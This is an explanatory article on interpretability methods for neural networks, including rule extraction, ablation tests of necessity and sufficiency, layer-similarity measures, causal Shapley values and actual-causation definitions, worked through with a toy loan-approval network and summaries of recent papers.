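The M-of-N rule, "at least one of the two bad marks", treats the marks equally. xDNN(ASP) might too, because in the XOR example it used the first rule from the tree to define a condition and the word "not" for the opposite case. If the loan network's tree started with the rule for approval, the program would derive "h1 is 0" when both bad marks are absent, approve when h1 is 0, and refuse everyone else. The applicant's explanation would then be that the program couldn't show that both marks were absent. That is an awkward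 reason for a refusal, but the applicant would learn more from it about what has to change than from either chain.

### Checking that a rule always holds

Rules that fit the training data perfectly can fail on new inputs. Gopinath and colleagues extracted rules from a network that recognises handwritten digits and kept only those without exceptions among the training images. On new images, one rule for the digit 2 was right 94.66% of the time. A rule for 5 had no exceptions among the new images, but that doesn't prove none exist.

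A proof has to cover every possible input. If every feature is yes-or-no, one can try every input, which means eight applicants for the loan network. Each additional feature doubles the number, so 30 features would give more than a billion. Features such as age or income can take many more than two values.

Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that the problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and for networks whose inputs and units are all 0 or 1. Given a counterexample, one can quickly confirm that a rule is false. But nobody knows an efficient method that can always find a counterexample or show that there is none, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. In the worst case, known methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

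Solvers can use the structure of ReLU networks. Once each hidden unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, so a rule is easy to check for that pattern. Checking every pattern is harder because there can be so many. The loan network has three hidden units, so it has at most 2³ = 8 patterns, but a network with 100 could have up to 2¹⁰⁰.

The worst case doesn't always occur in practice. Prophecy's solver proved the rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. This rule concerned the network's last layer, so probably little computation remained between the condition and the answer. The rule for the digit 2 concerned an earlier layer, and the solver ruled out six of the nine other digits but ran out of time on the remaining three. The whole attempt took 20 minutes.

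Even the successful proof covers only inputs and activations within the ranges that Gopinath and colleagues observed among the training images that satisfied the rule. Each time a proof fails, Prophecy narrows these ranges and tries again, down to a single image if necessary. A proof for a single image always succeeds, but it shows only what running the network on that image would show.

Wurm also examined whole sets of rules. It is at least as hard to check whether any ReLU network can satisfy all the rules, or whether the rules allow only one output for each input. A finite set of ordinary if-then rules can determine what a ReLU network computes only if the network gives the same output for every input. Otherwise, there is some small region where the output varies and each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere. One can rearrange the outputs slightly within that region without breaking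 any rule, so a different network would satisfy the same rules. This limit applies to exact outputs over continuous inputs. The bank has only eight possible applicants, and two rules completely describe its decisions on them.

Some researchers avoid the problem by building networks that are easier to translate. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extracting rules after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", because the rules only approximate the network. Its networks use units that can correspond exactly to logical formulas, so a formula can reproduce the network exactly. A bank that already uses an ordinary network would have to replace it to benefit. The loan network shows that ordinary networks can have exact rules too, at least for their decisions, but large ones rarely have rules that are both exact and short.

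## Testing a chain by changing the network's internal values

For the loan applicant (1, 1, 1), one chain of rules led from the missed payments through the unit h1 to the refusal. Both rules hold for all eight possible applicants, so every applicant who meets their conditions is refused. This doesn't establish that the refusal depends on h1. To test that, a researcher has to change h1 and recompute the score.

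### Necessity and sufficiency

A part of a network is *necessary* for an output if removing the part changes the output. It is *sufficient* if holding it fixed keeps the output the same no matter how the rest of the network varies.

Removing one bad mark doesn't change the applicant's refusal, but removing both does, so only the pair is necessary. But each bad mark is sufficient, because if either is held at 1, the bank refuses whatever the other two features are.

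Both tests also work on hidden units. For necessity, one sets a unit to 0 for this applicant. For sufficiency, one holds the unit at its value for this applicant, runs all eight applicants through the network, and counts the refusals:

| Unit | Score for (1, 1, 1) with the unit set to 0 | Decision | Refusals with the unit held at its value for (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | −1.4 | approve | 8 of 8 |
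| h2 | 1.6 | refuse | 2 of 8 |
| h3 | 1 | refuse | 6 of 8 |

Only h1 passes both tests. Holding h3 fixed gives six refusals out of eight, the same number the bank gives when nothing is held fixed. A sufficiency score means little unless it is compared with this baseline.

### Choosing the replacement value

To remove a unit, one has to put some other value in place of its activation. The usual choices are zero, the unit's average, or its value on another input (*resampling*). For h1 and the applicant (1, 1, 1), they give different scores:

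| Replacement for h1 | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.4 |
| Mean over the eight applicants | 1 | −0.4 |
| Value from a randomly drawn applicant | 0, 1 or 2 | −1.4, −0.4 or 0.6 |

Setting the unit to zero shows what happens when it is inactive. Replacing it with its mean removes the unit's information about this applicant but keeps its typical level, although any real input might not produce that value. For example, h2 has a mean of 0.25 but is always either 0 or 1. Resampling uses only values the unit actually takes, but the result varies between draws. Here the bank approves in six of eight draws.

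Setting one unit to a value taken from a real applicant can still create a combination that no applicant has, because the other units stay as they were. For example, no applicant has h1 at 0 and h2 at 1, and this combination gives a score of −1.4, lower than any real applicant's. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant and Han, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside the range a network normally produces. Some of these changes are harmless because the later layers don't react to them. In the loan network, raising both h1 and h2 by 10 moves them far outside their normal range but leaves the score unchanged.

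Grant and Han call other changes "pernicious" because they activate pathways that normally stay dormant. Suppose the loan network had a fourth unit, ReLU(h2 − h1). It would be 0 for every applicant because h2 is never larger than h1. But setting h1 to 0 for the applicant (1, 1, 1) would turn it on, and its effect on the score would then look like an effect of h1. Grant and Han reduce the problem by adding a training objective that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones.

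### Why a rule can hold for every input and fail under intervention

The second rule in the applicant's chain was "if h1 is at least 1, then refuse". If we set h1 to 1 for the applicant (1, 1, 1), the condition is still true, but the score is 1 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.4, and the bank approves.

The rule relies on h2 being 0 whenever h1 is 1. This holds among real applicants because h1 is 1 only when there is exactly one bad mark, and h2 is then 0. The intervention changes h1 but leaves both bad marks in place, so h2 still subtracts 1 and the rule fails.

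The rule still correctly describes the bank's decisions, and it also predicts the result of some interventions. For example, setting h1 to 1 for the approved applicant (0, 0, 1) raises the score to 0.6, which means a refusal. In this case h2 is 0, as it would be for a real applicant whose h1 is 1.

Adding h2 corrects the rule, which becomes "if h1 exceeds h2 by at least 1, then refuse". This rule holds for all eight applicants and for any values we set for h1 and h2, as long as h3 stays at 0 or 1. Observing activations alone gives no reason to prefer the longer rule, because both rules fit the observations perfectly.

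### Building a chain by cutting connections

Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, use interventions to choose the units in a chain. They work with image classifiers, and they intervene on the connections between units rather than on activations:

1. Choose a class, such as the digit 3, and collect images of it. The first target is the class's logit, and the first layer to test is the last hidden layer.
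2. For each unit in the layer, set the weights of its connections to the target to 0 and leave all other weights unchanged.
3. For each image, calculate the effect, which is the class's logit after the cut minus the original logit.
4. Use a z-test at the 0.05 level to check whether the average effect differs from zero.
5. Keep the units with a significantly negative effect, since the class's score drops without them. Label those with a significantly positive effect as noisy, and leave out the rest.
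6. Make the kept units the new targets and repeat the process one layer down, cutting all of a unit's connections to the targets at once. Continue until the input.

The z-test compares the average effect with its uncertainty:

z = mean effect / (standard deviation of the effects / √number of images)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. Ahmad and colleagues chose this test because, with enough images, the distribution under the null hypothesis is approximately normal. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024) published a version under the same title that uses a two-sided t-test at the same level, which allows for the extra uncertainty in small samples.

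The algorithm also works on the loan network. For the class "refuse", the examples are the six refused applicants, in the order of the table in the first section:

| Connection cut | Effect on each refused applicant's score | Mean | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to y | −1, −1, −2, −1, −1, −2 | −1.33 | −6.3 |
| h2 to y | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| h3 to y | 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

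The algorithm keeps h1, labels h3 as noisy and leaves out h2. Six examples are too few for a z-test. In a t-test with six values, the result must be beyond 2.57, so h3 would no longer count as noisy.

One layer down, h1 is the only target. Cutting the connection from x1 to h1 lowers the score by 1 for the four applicants with missed payments and doesn't change it for the other two, which gives a z of −3.2. Cutting the connection from x2 to h1 gives the same result. The finished graph therefore runs from both bad marks through h1 to the refusal, whereas the chains of rules included only one of the marks.

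But cutting a connection can give a different result from removing a feature. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), cutting x1's connection to h1 lowers the score to −0.4, so the missed payments appear necessary. Removing the missed payments themselves leaves the score at 0.6. The results differ because the cut leaves x1 connected to h2, so h2 still subtracts 1 for a second bad mark even though x1 no longer adds to h1.

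#### A test on a class, used for one image

Ahmad and colleagues (2024) average the effect over input samples of a certain class, as they explain in their supplement. The test therefore identifies units that matter for typical members of the class, and these may not be the units that matter for one member. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), removing h2 changes the score by 1, while removing h3 changes it by only 0.4. Yet h3 is significant in the z-test and h2 is not, because h2 is off for four of the six refused applicants.

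Ahmad and colleagues use the graph for a class to explain individual images. They pass an image's activations through the connections kept in the graph and draw the result as a heat map. In one example, a network had labelled a photo of a white wolf "Malamute", and the map highlighted the animal's head and body. The same units are used for every image of the class, so the graph could omit a unit that was decisive for this prediction but is idle on most of the class's images.

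One can check this by repeating the cuts on the single image, which requires no significance test.

#### How stable the graphs are

To test stability, Ahmad and colleagues ran the algorithm 1,000 times. They weakened connections to a random fraction of their original strength, from about 0 to a half, instead of cutting them completely. In four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, 98% to 100% of the units in the graphs appeared in every run. They concluded that the signals in the graphs are trustworthy.

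This result is weaker evidence than it seems. In the last hidden layer, the effect of weakening a connection is exactly proportional to the amount of weakening. Halving the connection from h1 to y halves all six effects, but it also halves their standard deviation, so z is still −6.3. The same units must therefore pass the test in every run. In lower layers, the result isn't guaranteed, because weakening a connection can switch units on or off. But the experiment varied only the strength of the intervention, so it didn't show whether another sample of images, or another network trained on the same data, would give the same graph.

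In a second experiment, they added noise to the images and measured how much the heat maps changed. Their maps were more stable than those of the other methods, including integrated gradients. But they used the same graph for the clean and noisy images, so the units behind the map could not change.

They also masked the units with the largest effects on a class. Accuracy on that class fell drastically when they masked fewer than 20% of the units in its graph. Even masking half of the graph's units removed at most 3.8% of a network's units on average, so the drop came from masking a small part of the network. This is evidence that the units are necessary as a group, though a comparison with masking the same number of random units would have made it stronger.

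Building a graph for one class from 100 images took 23 seconds for a small digit classifier and almost three hours for ResNet50V2, a much larger network. The digit classifier's graph for the digit 3 contained three of the six filters in the first layer and eight filters in the second. When many units are tested, some can pass a 0.05 cutoff by chance.

### Rules that predict when a unit matters

The rules in the previous section described which activations occur together. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents *MechaRule*, a method for finding rules that predict the result of an intervention. One such rule might be that removing a certain unit makes the model's answer wrong when the first number is divisible by 3.

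Sovrano and colleagues gave language models arithmetic problems with numbers from 0 to 299. A language model proposed properties that might distinguish the problems a tested model solved from those it didn't, and an algorithm combined the useful ones into rules. The team then looked for units whose removal changed at least a fifth of the answers in a group of problems. Each unit is one of the numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. To remove a unit, they replaced it with its average at that position, and only while the model was writing its answer.

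Testing every unit separately would take tens of thousands of ablations. MechaRule instead removes a large group of units, splits the group in half if the effect could be large enough, and continues until it reaches single units. It drops a group if the effect is confidently estimated to be too small. In Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct, this took 1.96% of the ablations needed for an exhaustive search of one set of candidates. Among units that made correct answers wrong, it found all 48 of the strongest and 120 of the 160 that qualified. It can miss a unit whose effect disappears when other units are removed with it.

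Qwen2-7B-Instruct solved 71.8% of the problems. MechaRule found 135 influential units, and for every solved problem, removing at least one of them made the answer wrong. The units were tested in separate ablations, so this 100% doesn't show what happens when all 135 are removed together. It is also easier to reach than it sounds, because removing a single unit in an early layer left at most 3% of the answers correct in one sample of correctly solved problems. Such a unit may be needed to write any sensible answer, so its necessity alone doesn't show that it does arithmetic.

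The attached rules are therefore more informative. For 114 of the 135 units, the rule predicted fairly well which unseen problems the ablation would affect, with a correlation of at least 0.70. But only 41 units reached that correlation when Sovrano and colleagues chose and scored the rules on all the eligible problems.

The list of "necessary" units clearly depends on how one removes them. Using the observed activation closest to the average as the replacement value, instead of the average for each position, reduced the number of units with rules from 135 to 50. Both sets could still account for every correct answer. Some of the reduction may come from no longer averaging each position separately.

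Ranking units by contribution also gave different results from ranking them by the effect of ablation. Of the 50 units with the largest contributions, 37 were in layer 27, near the output, and none were in layers 3 and 4. Of the 50 with the largest effects when removed, 42 were in layers 3 and 4. A late unit may add a lot to the answer's logit even though other units could replace it. An early unit may contribute little directly, but much of the later computation may depend on it. Sovrano and colleagues present their results as evidence that the units are necessary and do not claim that they are sufficient.

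### Groups that are necessary and sufficient

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested both properties, one prompt at a time. They recorded which units in Llama 3.1 8B contributed most on ten million prompts, and grouped units that often appeared together into what they call *communities*.

To measure the effect of an ablation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probabilities p of each possible next token with the new probabilities q:

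KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

It is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. For a given prompt and set of layers, a community has to pass all of these tests, in which removal means setting activations to zero:

- **Necessity:** removing the community gives a KL of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** removing all the other MLP units in those layers gives a KL of at most 0.2. A few units that are important on a large share of prompts stay on.
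- **Layer necessity:** removing the community as well gives a KL of at least 0.7.

The last test is included because some layers have little effect on a given prompt. If removing a whole layer didn't change the prediction, any group of units in that layer would seem sufficient.

One community has six units, each in a different layer, and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing the six units changed the model's first choice after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". On thousands of prompts ending in "an", removing the community gave a median KL of 4.99. Keeping only the community and four of the always-on units, out of 86,016 units in those layers, gave a median KL of 0.053.

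Shilov and colleagues then removed members of the community while all the other MLP units in the six layers, except the always-on ones, stayed off:

| Members removed | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The units in layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| The units in layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The loan network's bad marks are redundant in the same way. A researcher who ablated the six units one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Even the unit in layer 14, which preserves most of the behaviour by itself, is replaceable. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing a single unit raised the KL from 0.05 to 7.37.

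Communities of up to 128 units passed all the tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts. In a smaller comparison, the real communities passed for 9.94% of prompts, while communities with randomly exchanged members passed for 2.91%. The grouping therefore reflects real structure, although some arbitrary groups also pass the tests.

A community that passes the tests explains only part of a prediction. It is "sufficient" only in the tested layers and at the last token's position, while the attention layers, the other MLP layers and everything the model computed at earlier positions continue to work normally. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that passed in 12 or more layers at once.

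### Sufficient conditions with amplified activations

*WASD*, from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *WASD*, searches for the smallest set of activations that is sufficient for a language model's next token. It starts from the internal features of an attribution graph, which Yu and colleagues call neurons, and works as follows:

1. Make many versions of the prompt by deleting or replacing words.
2. For each version, record every feature's activation and its contribution to the output.
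3. For each feature, take the highest activation among these versions and multiply it by 6.5. The result is the value at which to hold the feature.
4. Add features in order of their average contribution, keeping each one only if it raises the *precision*. Stop when the precision reaches 90%.
5. Try dropping each feature, and leave it out if the precision stays at 90% or more.

The precision is a measure of sufficiency:

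precision = share of altered prompts that still give the original next token when the chosen features are held fixed

Yu and colleagues tested WASD on Gemma 2 2B with sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. They compared it with holding the features that had the largest contributions in the attribution graph:

| Features held fixed | Average number | Precision |
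|---|---|---|
| WASD | 1.53 | 91.9% |
| Top 3 in the attribution graph | 3 | 46.4% |
| Top 5 | 5 | 40.9% |
| Top 10 | 10 | 31.0% |

On CounterFact, a set of factual statements to complete, WASD reached 92.6% precision with an average of 2.82 features, while the baselines' top features by contribution reached 48% to 50%. Yu and colleagues tuned a multiplier for each baseline, so amplification alone doesn't explain WASD's advantage. But WASD keeps searching until it reaches 90% precision on altered prompts, so its search is largely designed to produce a result just above 90%, whereas the baselines choose features by contribution alone. Yu and colleagues also don't report how often the model gives the original token when no features are held fixed.

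They also describe WASD's explanations as more stable, because adding a neutral phrase such as "Note that," to the prompt changed the chosen features less. On SST-2, the average difference between the features chosen with and without the phrase was 0.048 for WASD and 0.052 for the top 10, well within the margin of error. WASD's advantage was clearer on CounterFact, where its average difference was 0.103, compared with 0.212 or more for the alternatives.

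A more basic problem is that the factor of 6.5 can make an irrelevant neuron count as a sufficient condition. In the loan network, steady income never changes a decision. For the approved applicant (0, 0, 1), h3 is 1, and holding it there gives two approvals among the eight applicants, the same as without intervention. Holding h3 at 6.5 subtracts 2.6 points from every score, so the highest score is 1 − 2.6 = −1.6 and the bank approves everyone. By WASD's definition, "h3 = 6.5" is then a sufficient condition for approval with 100% precision, although h3 had nothing to do with this applicant's approval.

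The condition was also false when the network made its prediction, since h3 was 1, not 6.5. WASD's conditions on a language model are also false on the original prompt, because an active feature can't reach 6.5 times its highest recorded activation there. The rule therefore doesn't apply to the run it is supposed to explain. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that too large a factor can exaggerate one feature's importance, and they tried different values before choosing 6.5 as the best balance between precision and size. A test of what produced the original token would hold the features at their original activations.

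WASD is more convincing as a way to control a model. Yu and colleagues used four Chinese prompts to find features that keep the output in Chinese, then held these features fixed while Gemma completed English sentences. The completions were in Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for instructions in the prompt and 14.8% for the top five features from attribution graphs. Amplifying these features can make the model write Chinese, but they may not be what normally makes it choose Chinese.

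### Similar layers are not causes of each other

TRACER, the method by Diallo and colleagues, draws what they call a causal map of a network by changing the input, not any internal values. It uses the activations on the original and altered inputs to measure how similar the layers are to each other. It merges neighbouring layers into one "causal node" if they are similar enough, then links two nodes if they are next to each other in the network or if any of their layers are similar enough. For one handwritten digit, TRACER reduced eight recorded layers of an image classifier to a chain of four nodes.

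The measure of similarity is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Its simplest form is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain two layers' activations on the same inputs, with each unit's average subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and if each layer has only one unit, it equals the squared correlation between the two units.

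Over the eight loan applicants, the CKA between h1 and h2 is 0.67, although neither unit affects the other. They are similar because both depend on the bad marks. The CKA between h1 and the score is lower, at 0.55, although h1 feeds directly into the score. CKA is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two layers influences the other. TRACER takes the order of its nodes from the network's architecture, which is already known.

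A high CKA doesn't even show that two layers perform the same computation. CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes. But a ReLU can give very different outputs for rotated activations, because rotation changes which of them are positive.

A low CKA can be equally misleading. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that started with two identical sets of activations. Moving the activations for a single input brought their CKA almost to zero, yet the classes remained just as easy to separate. The experimenters could also set several layers' CKA to almost any value while hardly changing what the network did. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) proves that irrelevant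 noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical activations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating features can push it towards zero.

CKA did well when *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) tested it on ten networks with the same design, trained from different starting weights. It correctly matched layers with their counterparts in another network 99.3% of the time. This tested resemblance between networks, without intervening on any layer.

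Diallo and colleagues also used their map to design smaller networks. The smallest had 0.06 million weights instead of 11.7 million, and its accuracy on handwritten digits was 99.48% instead of 99.64%. This shows that the original network was much larger than the task required, but it doesn't confirm the map, because the smaller network may do the task differently. Testing a link in the map would require changing the first node's activations in the original network and checking whether the second node and the output change.

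## Finding causes when inputs depend on one another

An applicant could easily have high debt and no missed payments, so we can remove the missed payments alone and still describe a possible person. With other data, changing one feature by itself can describe an impossible case. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of cholesterol. In a simple version, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, so a patient with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 70 must have a total of 190. If we change only the total to 180, a network that takes all three numbers as inputs will still compute an output, and any difference in that output will look like an effect of total cholesterol.

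Standard causal models allow impossible combinations of LDL, HDL and total cholesterol, because one can intervene on all three variables at once. Beckers and colleagues therefore add *constraints*, which limit the combinations that a model allows. Lowering the total to 180 then becomes ambiguous, because the reduction could come from harmful LDL or beneficial HDL, and the network might respond differently to each.

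### The network's output and the world behind it

One feature can also cause another, as when high debt leads to missed payments. The explanation then depends on whether one wants to know what caused the network's output or what caused the features in the real world.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how easily the two get mixed up. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading follows this formula, where diabetes is 1 or 0:

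glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 × diabetes + noise

Suppose the reading is 129, and ignore the noise. If the patient ate 110 units of carbohydrates at breakfast, the reading can be explained without diabetes, since 85 + 44 = 129. If the patient ate only 10 units, the reading would have been 89 without diabetes, so diabetes accounts for the other 40. For a given reading, a large breakfast is therefore evidence against diabetes, and ordinary Shapley values for a good network give a high carbohydrate intake a negative contribution.

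As a description of the prediction, this is correct. As a statement about the disease, it is absurd, because one large breakfast doesn't protect anyone from diabetes. Martin and Haufe correct it by changing how Shapley values treat the features that are already in place. The importance of a feature X, given a set S of other features, becomes:

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here Y is the actual diagnosis and E is an average. Setting the glucose level by intervention cuts its links to both breakfast and diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate then doesn't help predict diabetes, so carbohydrates get a value of zero. Because the formula describes the diagnosis rather than a particular network's output, zero would be wrong for a network that uses carbohydrate intake.

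Other causal variants still use the model's output but change how they fill in the features that have not yet been set. *Causal SHAP*, for example, sets a feature's value and lets that change affect other features. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) compares it with plain SHAP on a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y. One model estimates M as 0.5X + 0.5Y. Its average estimate is 0.5, and its estimate when X and Y are both 1 is 1. If only Y = 1 is known, X is probably high too, so the expected estimate under plain SHAP is 0.889. Under Causal SHAP it is only 0.75, because Y doesn't cause X and setting Y to 1 therefore has no effect on X. As a result, Y's contribution falls from 0.19 under plain SHAP to 0.125 under Causal SHAP, and X's rises from 0.31 to 0.375.

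A second model in the same example predicts Y from X and M, and its estimate is M. Both versions of SHAP give X and M 0.25 each, although the model ignores X. X gets credit because it causes M in the world, which may be useful to know but doesn't describe what the model did.

These methods also require knowing which features cause which. *Causal SHAP* (2025) infers this from data with the *PC algorithm*. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of features and removes a link if the two features are statistically independent after accounting for some set of other features. It then works out directions for the remaining links.

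In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) estimate each feature's average effect on the network's output from recorded inputs and outputs, as if the feature were a medical treatment. They do not need a causal graph, but they must assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the feature and the output, and that every value of the feature can occur with any combination of the other features' values. Total cholesterol violates the second assumption when LDL and HDL are also features, because their values determine the total.

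### A definition of an actual cause

Shapley values divide credit among features, whereas a definition of actual causation identifies the features, or sets of features, that caused a particular outcome. Checking whether the outcome would have happened without them can miss a cause. Halpern (2015) illustrates this in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it if she had not thrown.

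The definition handles this case by keeping some facts as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives.

Let M be a structural causal model and u the values of the outside factors. X is a set of variables with actual values x, and φ is the outcome. X = x is an *actual cause* of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and φ both actually happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
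- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and there are other values x′ for X, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w prevents the outcome. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The sign ⊨ means "is true in", the square brackets contain the interventions, and ¬ means "not". W is the *contingency*, which can be empty.

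In a model whose only variables are the three inputs and the decision, the bank refuses the loan applicant (1, 1, 1), who has missed payments (x1), high debt (x2) and steady income (x3). It would still refuse if any single input changed, or if steady income changed together with either missed payments or high debt. It would approve if the applicant had neither missed payments nor high debt. Holding the remaining inputs fixed makes no difference, because no input depends on another here. The only actual cause of the refusal is therefore {x1, x2}, the missed payments and high debt together. Halpern gets the same result for a forest fire when lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start it, and calls each of them "part of a cause".

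Earlier versions of the definition also allowed contingencies that did not happen. If the high debt was set to 0, the missed payments decided the outcome, so each bad mark was a cause by itself. This reasoning still appears in some work on explaining classifiers. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) measures a cause's *responsibility* by how many additional changes it needs to alter the classification. Each bad mark needs one, so it would get less responsibility than a feature that can change the decision alone.

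### Adding a hidden unit changes the causes

The calculation above treats the network as a single step from features to decision, as *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) does for image classifiers. Including the network's units, to trace the steps inside it, can change the answer.

Suppose h2 also counts as a variable. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), its actual value is 1, so AC2 allows us to hold it there. If we now remove the missed payments, h1 falls to 1 and the score is:

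y = 1 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.4

The bank approves, so x1 is a cause by itself, and x2 is too, by the same calculation. The pair {x1, x2} is no longer minimal, so it is no longer a cause.

One can object that this state never arises on a real input, since an applicant with only one bad mark has h2 = 0.

AC2 does not require the changed state to be possible, though, and Halpern defends a similar result in the forest fire example. Suppose the model records whether the fire started through lightning alone, the match alone, or both. Holding the first two at "no" makes the lightning a cause by itself. Halpern considers this desirable, since including those variables suggests that the modeler cares how the fire started. Without the lightning, the forest would still have burned, but through a different mechanism. Likewise, without the missed payments, the bank would still have refused, but h2 would have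 been off. An engineer tracing the network might care about that difference, but the applicant has little reason to.

A more formal response is to restrict which states count. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) ranks states by how normal they are and considers only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. If states in which a variable departs from its own equation count as less normal, this rule excludes the state with one bad mark and h2 at 1, and {x1, x2} is again the only cause. But applying the rule to every variable would also stop Suzy's throw from counting as a cause, because it counts only if we consider a state in which Billy's rock misses even though its equation makes it hit. So someone has to judge which impossible states are acceptable.

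Without such a restriction, adding variables can keep changing whether an event counts as a cause. Halpern constructs a series of models in which the same event alternates between cause and non-cause infinitely often, although no new variable changes the relationships among the old ones. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests looking for a point after which further variables no longer change the answer.

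A neural network might seem to settle the matter, because its units are given. But another network can make the same decisions with different units. Replace h1 and h2 with one unit:

g = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

y = 1 − g − 0.4 h3

This network gives all eight applicants the same scores as the loan network. For (1, 1, 1), g is 0. Holding g at 0 keeps the score at 0.6 whichever bad marks we remove, so neither mark is a cause by itself, but the pair is. Two banks that would give each applicant the same score could therefore report different causes if they included their networks' hidden units in the causal model. A bank can avoid this problem when explaining the decision to the applicant by using a causal model with only the inputs.

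### Computing every minimal cause

Strobel and colleagues apply the definition to networks whose inputs depend on one another. They combine a causal model of the inputs with the network but do not include hidden units as variables.

Suppose the applicant missed payments because of the high debt, so x1 = x2. Removing the debt now removes the missed payments as well, and the score falls to −0.4. High debt is therefore a cause by itself, but missed payments are not, because removing them leaves the debt in place. Anyone who ignored the dependency would report both together as the cause, although high debt alone is enough.

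This means that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had never run up the debt. Paying off the debt today wouldn't necessarily get the applicant a loan, since the missed payments would still be on file.

Checking every possible cause and contingency quickly becomes impractical. Each variable can be part of the cause, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation, so n variables allow up to 3ⁿ combinations. For 28 variables, that is about 23 trillion. Strobel and colleagues use *branch and bound*, which rules out many combinations at once:

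1. Go through the candidate causes from smallest to largest, and skip any that contain a cause already found.
2. Switch the candidate's variables to their opposite values. Leave open whether each other variable follows its equation or stays at its actual value.
3. Calculate the range of values that each variable could take, and from these a range for the network's output.
4. If the decision stays the same across the whole range, discard these combinations. If it changes across the whole range, the candidate is a cause.
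5. If the range includes both decisions, pick an open variable and examine its two options separately.

After finding a cause, the search continues until it also finds the smallest contingency for that cause. To carry ranges through yes-or-no equations, the algorithm replaces "a and b" with ab, "a or b" with a + b − ab, and "not a" with 1 − a. These formulas give the same results as ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1.

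For the loan applicant with x1 = x2, the algorithm tests the candidate {x2} by setting x2 (high debt) to 0. Then x1 (missed payments) either follows its equation to 0 or stays at 1, so it lies between 0 and 1. As a result, h1 lies between 0 and 1 and h2 is 0, so the score lies between −0.4 and 0.6. This range includes both decisions, so the algorithm splits it. If x1 follows its equation, the score is −0.4, and high debt is a cause with an empty contingency. If x1 stays at 1, the score is 0.6. The candidates {x1}, {x3} and {x1, x3} all leave the refusal in place, and every other candidate contains x2, so high debt is the only cause.

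Strobel and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated causal models and small networks, with a limit of 180 seconds per prediction. It finished every run with up to 28 variables, taking a median of 34.5 seconds at that size. With 20 variables, it took 5.8 seconds and exhaustive search took 92 seconds. Exhaustive search never finished within the limit with 22 or more variables. Whenever both methods finished, they found the same causes.

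There was more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of runs, and 29.6% of all completed runs had at least 15. Of the 10,885 causes found, only 52 consisted of a single variable, and about 40% had more than eight. A complete list can therefore be too long to serve as an explanation. Since the models were artificial, these percentages don't show how common multiple causes are in practice.

#### Food assistance

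For a more realistic test, Strobel and colleagues trained a network on data from SNAP, the largest food-assistance program in the United States. The network flags households whose benefits may need a review. It has 20 yes-or-no inputs, ten of which follow from the others. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" follows from "has an elderly member" and "has a disabled member".

The flagged households in the test data had 11 different profiles. Ignoring the dependencies raised the median number of causes per profile from 23 to 50. Of the 1,118 causes found this way, 14.9% were spurious, meaning the household would still be flagged once the ten derived inputs were recomputed. Only 14.8% exactly matched a cause found with the causal model. On the artificial models, 5% were spurious and 74.3% were valid but not minimal, like the pair of bad marks when debt leads to missed payments.

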